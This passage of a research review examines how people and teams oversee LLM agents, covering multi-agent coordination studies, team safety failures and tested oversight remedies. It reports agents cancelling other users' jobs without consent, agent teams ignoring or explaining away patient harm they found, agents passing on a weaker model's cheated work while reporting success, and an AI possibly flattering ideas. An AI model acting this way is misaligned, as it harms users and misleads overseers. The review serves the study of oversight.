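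Adding up each person's fan-out also overstates what a team can supervise. If three people run five agents each, the 15 agents form 105 pairs that could hand work to each other, and in 75 of those pairs the agents belong to different people. Most pairs in a real project would never interact, but the estimate of 3 minutes per agent includes no time for finding out what a colleague's agent did with the work.

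### When everyone has their own agent

Two studies from 2026 examine interactions between agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated several users' agents sharing a scarce resource, with 77 scenarios across four settings and up to five models. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator agent that received everyone's requests.

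In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to finish a list of jobs overnight. The jobs share a budget of tokens, the units AI companies use to measure text, that is too small to cover them all. In the second, programmers' agents compete to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline. In the third, a clinic is fully booked, and an agent can give an urgent patient an appointment only by moving someone else's. In the fourth, personal assistants put together a group meal order or book a trip, and one user has made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

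The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Program corrections | Value of corrections made in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and the other patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |
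| Personal assistants | The user's request honoured | About half as often as with one agent | |

The agents failed in several ways, some of them much like the human failures in earlier experiments. In the token setting, fewer agents took part as teams grew. Among agents using Claude Sonnet 5, 66% acted in teams of four and only 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different jobs. Agents using GPT or Qwen models cancelled or shrank another user's job without the agreement of that user's agent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a manager who looked only at the total would see an improvement and could miss that one user's agent had stopped another user's experiment.

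Having the information was often not enough. In clinic scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's teams sometimes failed to book an urgent patient in time, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Letting the agents message each other didn't necessarily help either, perhaps because everyone could already read the shared patient notes. Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded in 81% of runs without messaging and about 70% with it.

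The personal assistants' failures would be particularly hard for a supervisor to spot. In 94 to 99% of the completed runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request, but the request had reached its working context by the time it placed the order in only 47 to 67%. Anyone reading the log afterwards would see the message and could easily assume that the agent had known about the request when it placed the order. A supervisor of the release team could make the same mistake by seeing that the developer's agent had passed on the note about skipped records and concluding that the tester's agent had taken it into account.

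Different settings needed different remedies. A lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped with the token budget. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking and acting on information raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. For the personal assistants, Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely helped. Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of those reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. The figure rose to 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

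These settings exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers designed them so that users' requests would conflict. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every user's request in one place, which a company may not be able to arrange.

### Why a team of agents checks less than one agent

The users in *Worse Together* wanted different things, but a software team normally has a common goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that share a goal and still found that teams often behaved less safely than a single agent using the same model.

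In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, sending a patient away cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, because meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

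In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. Yet on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A buyer therefore can't estimate how a team of agents will behave from how safely one agent behaves or how capable the model is.

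Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had found that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. Agents in teams often kept to their own part. Even those that found the harm were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else.

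If these three behaviours caused the gap, it should shrink when the researchers compare runs in which the agents behaved alike. The table shows each arrangement's lead over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, before and after this adjustment.

| Arrangement | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
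| Team with a named safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

Adjusting for the three behaviours reduces the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9, so they account for 84% of it. The safety lead was one of the eight programmer agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification that the manager agent wrote before dividing up the work. The adjustment barely changes the document's effect, so the document probably worked in another way, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

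Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably solve the problem. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety issues. Skitka found a similar result with people when she made both members of a flight crew responsible for the instruments. Making one agent responsible worked better, possibly because it could no longer assume that another would run the test.

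The 84% figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers didn't randomly assign which teams tested their program, so those teams may have differed in other ways. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one of the five models. The teams that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money, so a higher safety score isn't the same as catching an error. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice between lives and cost as the right one, which is reasonable here, but it means the experiment mostly measured a change in priorities that nobody had asked for.

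Newer models still have trouble with work that is assigned to nobody. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed models in small teams and scored them only on tasks they could solve alone. When the team needed something that was no one's job, GPT-6 Astra dealt with it in 87% of tests, Claude Fable 5.1 in 54% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5%. The leading models' pass rate also fell from 97% to 81% when they took over a job in which a weaker model had cheated. An agent that accepts flawed work from another agent passes the flaw on and reports success.

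### What this means for the people in charge

In all three studies, no person watched the agents work or tried to catch their mistakes, so the results can't show how many errors people would find. They do suggest that people would need to check the exchanges between agents. A developer who has tested her agent thoroughly on its own has learned only part of what it will do among other agents. Many of the failures happen between agents with different owners, where each person can see half of the exchange and may reasonably think the other half is a colleague's concern.

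The evidence suggests that one person should be responsible for the combined result and have the authority to change anyone's part. In the release team, that person would count the records regardless of what the agents had reported. But this evidence comes from software agents, which will usually test the whole program if told to, whereas people in several experiments felt responsible and still checked no better. The person responsible would also need time, and someone with five agents that each take 3 minutes of every 15 has none left.

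If one coordinator replaced everyone's agents, it would see all the requests, but the problem might move from the agents to the people. The coordinator would belong to nobody in particular, so each user could leave the supervision to the others. No study appears to have tested both arrangements with human supervisors.

### What happens to the second look

Two large experiments show how people work with an LLM teammate in place of a human one. For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,234 people and randomly paired each with a human or an AI. Each pair had 40 minutes to produce as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The AI, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an advertisement. The researchers did not reveal whether a partner was a human or an AI until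 the end, but about 95% of people with an AI partner had recognised it as one.

According to the paper's October 2026 revision, people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner. The United Nations University's summary of an earlier version gave figures of 137% more messages and 20% fewer edits, so the size of these effects seems to depend heavily on the analysis. In both versions, people with an AI partner wrote and socialised less and gave more instructions.

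People with an AI partner also produced 50% more advertisements each. Independent raters scored the text in these advertisements higher and the images slightly lower. When the researchers ran advertisements from both kinds of team on the social network X, they performed about equally well. The study had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the AI added.

Ju and Aral's raters judged whether the text was clear, relevant and engaging, so an advertisement that misdescribed the report could have scored well. The study did not measure error detection, but its design suggests how working with AI may reduce checking. Both people in a human pair had to confirm a submission, while one person's decision was enough with an AI partner. And if each person produces 50% more advertisements in the same time, each advertisement gets a third less human time.

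People also handed more work to the AI after praising what it had done. Its share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher in the minutes after the praise, whereas praise between human partners made no significant difference. Handing over more may be sensible, because the AI wrote well, but people were judging the text by how it read and would have praised a fluent mistake too.

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, compares people working alone with people working in pairs. The study covered 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Each pair had one commercial and one research specialist, and half the pairs and half the individuals had an AI based on GPT-4. Experts who didn't know how people had worked then rated the proposals.

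Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. On average, adding a second person barely improved quality when the first had AI. Pairs with AI were more likely than individuals with AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06).

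This experiment didn't plant errors either, but one of its measures comes closer to measuring oversight. Everybody produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI, alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. Random choice would give 20%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people knew ideas they had developed with its help less thoroughly. The AI groups still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better to begin with. The weaker judgement would do more harm if some of an agent's proposals were dangerous rather than mediocre.

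Replacing each pair with one person and an AI, as a manager might after reading these results, could let more errors through. If two people each caught 60% of errors independently, 16% would escape, but with only one of them checking, 40% would. Real pairs seldom check so independently, but the Procter & Gamble pairs had different training, which should have helped them notice different things. A research specialist might see that a package can't be manufactured, while a marketer working with AI might not. Without AI, individuals' proposals leaned towards their own field. With AI that difference disappeared, so a marketer can now submit a technically detailed plan that she can't check, and readers may not be able to tell from the plan that she lacks the expertise.

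If the second person adds little to the writing, the same results support having her examine the finished proposal independently instead of helping to write it. The company would save less time than it hoped and might lose a few outstanding proposals. Neither experiment tested this arrangement.

### The experiment that is missing

Very little research seems to exist yet on several people jointly supervising several LLM agents. Each participant in *ParallelPilot* supervised their own agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, deliberately covers only cases with a single person in charge. Its framework could accommodate several people giving instructions, but its analysis of responsibility does not easily extend to that case.

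In the closest experiment, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators supervising a group of independent robots. Specialisation among operators was correlated with performance, and there were signs that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity. Their simulation suggested that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum. For the release team, that would mean giving the developer three agents even if the formula allows five, so that she has time to open the file her agent left for the tester's agent.

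## Which remedies have been tested and how well they work

With three agents instead of five, the release team's developer would have more time to check their work, but she could still miss the lost customers. She also has to suspect a problem, choose a check that could reveal it, act on the result and tell her colleagues. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these steps, but several made people faster or more trusting without helping them catch more errors.

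### Warning people that the agent will fail

One way to help people notice failures is to tell them to expect some. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tried this on the simulated drone in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. Each of the 30 teams had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, and an experimenter who posed as a software pilot. Every team had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, then flew five missions.

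Ten teams received trust-calibration training. Their slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to malfunctions. In the practice mission, the pilot was slow to answer, so a researcher told participants to resend their message. Ten other teams received coordination training, meant to improve communication, and the last ten learned only the basics.

From the second mission on, the researchers introduced failures. The pilot failed three times. It kept asking for information it had already received, flew at the wrong speed and altitude, and went through a simulated hijacking like the one in the earlier drone experiment. The equipment failed four times, for example when the photographer's flight data disappeared.

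Teams with the calibration training did not overcome more failures of either kind than teams that learned only the basics. But after the last mission, they agreed more strongly than both other groups with the statement "I trusted the pilot". The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence.

It is doubtful that this steadier trust was better calibrated, although Johnson and colleagues interpret it that way. All the teams had been through the same failures, and nothing suggests that the most trusting group judged the pilot most accurately. The warning may simply have made the failures less disappointing. It also could do little to change what people did, because only the pilot could fly the drone, so even a suspicious navigator had to keep working with the pilot. The release team's tester can refuse to use a script, so a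 warning might help her more.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

Planted errors can remind people every day of a warning they would otherwise hear only once. Airport security uses a version of this called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they caught them. This is meant to solve two problems. Real threats are so rare that searching can feel pointless, and screeners may never find out about the ones they miss.

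The release team has both problems, because a good agent rarely loses records. If a colleague planted an error in one of every 20 jobs, the tester would encounter one about every three hours of ten-minute checks, and she would find out if she missed it. The team would also slowly learn how good her checks are. If she caught 15 of the first 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

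Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in code, to measure detection. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether planting errors improves it. Feedback did seem to help both Dissanayake's participants and people who shared a monitoring job. But the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct solution, so a team might have to plant errors very often.

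Planting errors is also riskier in software than at an airport, because a planted bug is a real bug until somebody removes it, whereas a fake knife exists only on the screener's display. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of the planted errors, and that person can't also review the same work independently. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's own mistakes, or the tester will become good at finding only the planted ones.

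### Holding people accountable

An employer can also try to make people check more by holding them responsible for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this using flight scenarios with pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In the scenarios, pilots could miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged, or follow it when it was wrong. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

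Afterwards, the researchers compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This comparison can't show that the feeling caused the checking, so it doesn't establish that companies should try to make people feel accountable.

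Suppose that 100 pilots are careful by habit and 100 are not. Of the careful pilots, 80 feel accountable and 20 don't, and 80% of each group double-check. Of the others, 20 feel accountable and 80 don't, and 40% of each group double-check. If researchers compare everyone who feels accountable with everyone who doesn't, they will find that 72% of the first group double-check and only 48% of the second. The feeling has no effect in this example, and the gap appears because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

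Double-checking could also have led pilots to describe themselves as accountable, rather than the other way around. Only the imposed accountability properly tested cause and effect, and it had no significant effect. But it may not have made pilots feel more accountable, in which case the effect of feeling accountable is still untested.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing expected signals that had never appeared. This is a problem for any system that relies on people signing off their own work. A tester could honestly report that the record count had matched when she had only assumed it would.

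Organisations may like accountability because it is easy to impose, and it has worked in at least one other experiment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Teams of software agents also did better work with a named safety lead, although that lead also had authority over the whole program.

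### Making people think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice. In the first, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

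The analysis covered 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals. They had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate substitute that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but in a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates. The ordinary displays showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| Average result | No AI | Ordinary display | Forced thinking |
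|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best complete swap, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove, but they still did worse on these cases than people who had no AI at all. The ordinary display lowered performance by 41 percentage points, and forced thinking recovered 19 of them. The three versions of forced thinking did not differ significantly.

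Overall accuracy did not improve, even though people caught more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, people with the ordinary display removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people with forced thinking, by a rough calculation from the averages. Forced thinking made people more willing to reject the AI, but not clearly better at telling when to do so. It would still be worth using in work where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

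People rated the systems that forced them to think as more complex. Across all participants, liking and trust were only slightly lower for these systems, and the differences could be due to chance. Liking and trust fell significantly among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also gained the most from the remedy. On a five-point scale, this group's desire for frequent use fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while people who enjoy such thinking less showed no significant change.

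In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says participants disliked the interventions. Riva, another researcher in the article, expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems. This tolerance matters because a developer who can switch off her agent's permission prompts can probably switch off a 30-second delay too.

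A later experiment applied forced thinking to the plans that LLMs write before starting a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

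People asked to look for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people asked to consider a changed step. But they did not accept it significantly less often than people asked no question, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add one. None of the questions detectably increased the workload. Users found the question about a changed step more helpful, even though those who answered it over-relied the most.

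The study's published statistical model contradicts its raw findings, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the model, which adjusts for individual differences, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly compared with people who answered no question. The model also reverses the raw finding that people judged faulty work less accurately than error-free work. The model may have correct and incorrect judgments coded the wrong way round, in which case the question about assumptions did help.

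Neither experiment shows whether people would keep thinking after weeks of such questions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly evaluated these methods within single sessions. A tester who must name an assumption before every release could soon type the same one each time out of habit, much as users learn to press "yes".

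### Correcting the plan or the steps

Reviewing a plan gives people a chance to correct a mistake before the agent makes it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a now very old model. The agent planned six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and carried them out in a simulation. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed.

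Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers expected this involvement to improve trust calibration, meaning that people would trust correct plans and results and distrust incorrect ones.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Their trust matched the plan's quality only about half the time, whether or not they could edit. Someone who trusted every plan would have done as well, since half of the original plans were correct. Participants trusted most of the plans, and one said, "I do not find any space for improvement".

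The measure is somewhat strict, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The flawed plan for repaying a credit card still led to the right result in 78% of cases when nobody intervened, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The plan for two currency exchanges is a better test. It put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the second exchange never happened. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

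Editing helped a little with that plan. The task succeeded in 10 to 13% of cases when people could edit and never when they couldn't. But editing also damaged good plans. For a simple request to set some alarms, success fell from about 92% to 79%. Editing raised the average success rate across the three flawed plans from roughly 39% to 42%, but lowered it across the three correct ones from 67% to 61%. At those rates, editing would help overall only if more than about two-thirds of an agent's plans were flawed. Most of these differences are small and uncertain, but better agents produce fewer flawed plans, which makes editing more likely to do harm.

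Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so participants were not passive. This is another case of plenty of behavioural oversight but little effective oversight. Claude Code users also reject many plans, but that doesn't show that their oversight is effective.

Stepping in while the agent worked was slightly more useful. When planning a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people could check by comparing the two. The task succeeded in 22 to 23% of cases when people could correct individual actions and in 3 to 6% when they could not. But across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly affected success or people's ability to tell good results from bad.

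People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. He and colleagues paid those involved in both stages for forty minutes instead of the expected thirty. People became less confident in the stage they were involved in. Some doubt was reasonable because the agent failed almost half the time, but their lower confidence did not help them tell which results to doubt.

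### Getting people to tell each other

The coordination training in the drone study targeted the last step of the oversight chain, in which people pass on what they know. The slides told participants what information each colleague had and encouraged them to share their own, but most of the training came from the pilot's behaviour during the practice mission. It sent its own information sooner than usual, and if the navigator or photographer hadn't sent a necessary fact, the pilot asked for it after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The pilot went back to its ordinary script for the next five missions.

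The habit seems to have lasted. Teams with coordination training had a higher ratio of information pushed to information pulled than both other groups. These trained teams also took their photographs more efficiently than teams that had learned only the basics, but the published test appears to treat hundreds of targets as separate results, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

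These teams were also more likely than teams with basic instruction to overcome the pilot's failures (p = 0.024). They were no better at overcoming the equipment failures, which often required an unusual solution such as sending a message through a third teammate. The teams had practised a routine in training, which may not have prepared them to abandon it.

Johnson and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with pilot failures. Their result comes from three pilot failures in each of ten teams and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is also only partly about detection. Teams had to notice the wrong altitude and the hijacking, but when the pilot kept asking for the same fact, they only had to keep answering. The main analysis combines all three failures.

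Still, this remedy is one of the easiest to apply, because it changed little more than the pilot's timing in one practice mission. An LLM agent could always behave this way. The release team's agent could ask the tester which customers have incomplete details before it converts any records, then tell everyone afterwards how many it skipped. The drone study suggests that the people on the team might then share more with each other too.

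### Which remedies caught more errors

| Remedy | Effect on errors | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people about the agent | No more failures overcome | Trust stayed higher on one question |
| Imposing accountability | No significant effect among pilots, but less automation bias in another experiment | |
| Forced thinking about AI advice | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, but no better accuracy overall | Systems seemed more complex |
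| Looking for a plan's assumptions | Better than another question, but not clearly better than none | No detectable extra workload |
| Editing the agent's plan | One flawed plan improved, several good ones damaged | More mental demand, less confidence |
| Approving each action | Better results on one task of six | More effort, less confidence |
| Coordination training | More of the pilot's failures overcome, but not the equipment's | Faster photographs, more information shared |

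The evidence for better detection is clearest for forced thinking, weaker for coordination training, and mixed for accountability. Having people approve each action helped when the agent's mistake was clearly visible. The warning mainly preserved trust. Microsoft's redesigned display for its web agent mainly made people faster and more confident, but they missed as many wrong answers as before.

Forced thinking and coordination training both changed what people did, while the warning mostly just gave them information about the agent. The release team could have the tester write down how many customers she expects before she opens the agent's report. If she expects 5,000 and finds 4,800, she has a discrepancy to explain and is less likely to accept the agent's number just because it is the only one she has seen.

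## How laboratory conditions differ from work with LLM agents

A tester who writes down how many customers she expects is guarding against an error that a good agent might make once in 500 jobs, but participants in most of the experiments met an error every few minutes. They also usually worked for a few hours at most, on work that wasn't their own, with an agent that didn't change. Some of these differences make people look better at oversight than they would be at work, and others make them look worse.

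### How rare the errors are

People who often find errors have good reason to keep looking for them, and errors were frequent in these experiments. In the programming experiment, two of every three solutions were flawed. Half of the permission requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, and the aid in Skitka's flight task failed at 12 of 100 events.

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

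*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They did this slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of all cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

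| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the number of cancers, but in the clinic the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them, which should have made them more careful there.

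Researchers often describe such results with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) measures how much evidence they want before they report one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. This shift in how much evidence people wanted was about as large for professionals as for novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so 1.80 may be an overestimate.

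If the release team's tester shifted their criterion, they would see that 200 customers were missing but decide they were probably duplicates, because every odd count so far has had an innocent explanation. But people may also look less carefully. By a rough calculation from the mammogram study's averages, radiologists had a higher criterion at work (0.16 against −0.28) and lower sensitivity (1.37 against 1.79). In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

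Planted-error studies may therefore overstate how many errors people catch at work. In the mammogram study, the odds of missing a cancer were about three times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory. If the same ratio applied to the programmers, who fixed 39% of silent defects, they would fix only about 17% in ordinary work. That figure is only illustrative, because nobody appears to have tested the prevalence effect on reviews of an agent's work. The tasks also differ, since a radiologist looks at every image, while the programmers mostly failed earlier, by not thinking of a relevant check. Anthropic's tester study is less likely to overstate detection in this way, because each tester encountered only one dangerous command.

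Even when errors are fairly common overall, each kind may be very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A tester who regularly finds badly formatted phone numbers could still overlook missing customer records.

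Feedback in some laboratory experiments, by contrast, may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Workers seldom get feedback this often. The gap between the radiologists' two settings was still large, however, even though they weren't told about the cancers they missed.

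### People with something to lose

A student who misses a red gauge in a simulated cockpit loses nothing, and neither does a paid tester who approves a dangerous command in a test environment. A developer who approves one on a real project may have to repair the damage and explain it to colleagues, so we might expect her to check more carefully.

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues provide some evidence that developers check an agent's work more closely when more depends on it. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 developers by video for about an hour each, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. One developer said of work on a larger system, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." If nobody knew exactly what the code did, colleagues could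 not rely on it for their own decisions. With prototypes, developers let the agent do almost anything and checked much less.

These developers also prevented errors in ways that most experiments don't allow. They listed things the agent must never delete, split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest part of the code themselves. In the programming experiment, the participant could act only after the task was fixed and the agent had written its solution. Experiments like this probably understate what a careful developer can achieve, because they test only the last stage of oversight.

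But professionals also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They skimmed the agent's summaries and function names for anything odd, and relied on its plan, on passing tests and, with unfamiliar technology, on the agent's own judgement. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though this is a reasonable check only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

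Most of the developers never actively watched the agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave it small, quick jobs. Reviewing was also repetitive. An agent asked to fix one thing might change others, so the developer had to read everything again.

People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and these developers also had generous budgets and early access to new tools. High stakes probably make professionals more careful, but the mammogram study suggests that caring about the outcome isn't enough to keep oversight from failing.

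### An hour in the laboratory, months at work

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. At that rate, they use it for about 260 hours in three months, far longer than any of the planted-error experiments lasted. During that time people could learn where an agent fails, become careless, or both.

Yu and colleagues followed reviewers on open-source projects for up to six months. Over that time, 52% of the reviewers became more likely to approve agents' code, 28% became less likely and 20% didn't change. Overall, reviewers asked for changes half as often in their later reviews (5.6% against 11.2%). Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before.

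Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers were only responding to better agents. But each reviewer's later reviews also came at later dates, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of better agents.

Users of coding agents also seem to delegate more with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They may be stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each action in advance. However, people who distrust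 the agent may stop using it before their 750th session, so the figures don't show that each user became more permissive.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and again found both increases and decreases in caution. One participant recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. Reviewing was the only one of six development tasks on which people did not, on average, report saving time.

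People may also lose the skill they need to check the work, a risk that both Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues describe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found only one study that directly showed clinicians losing skill after using AI.

In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared only procedures done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill.

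Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so doctors should have found more, which makes the fall harder to dismiss. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure, however, hardly changed.

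A larger, prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same decline. It covered 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors, whose unassisted detection of polyps did not change significantly after they had used AI. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the detection rate was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest loss, but together the two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use harms this skill.

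Short experiments could therefore overstate or understate how often people miss errors in long-term work. The programmers fixed more silent defects in their second round than in their first, and months of useful feedback might have helped them fix even more, but most workers get much less feedback than that. On balance, the field evidence suggests that people check less over time, but it doesn't show whether they miss more errors as a result.

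### Agents that keep changing

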